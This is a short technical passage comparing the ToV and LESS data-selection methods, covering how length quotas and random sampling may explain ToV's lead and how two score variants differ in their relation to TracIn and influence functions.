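But ToV and LESS differ in more than their estimators. In the main results, ToV chose only half of its subset by highest score and the rest at random. It also divided the candidates into ten groups by length and took equal numbers from each, because short examples have noisier scores. Su and colleagues found that quotas by length and source could make otherwise failing scores useful, so these choices might account for much of ToV's lead.

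The paper also describes two versions of the score. Method A restarts each pass from the base model and, like TracIn, ignores how later training alters an example's effect. Method B continues from the model already trained on the target, so earlier effects pass through the later steps. Method B's score approaches the classical influence function if training converges to a strict local minimum. Nevertheless, Method A selected somewhat better data.
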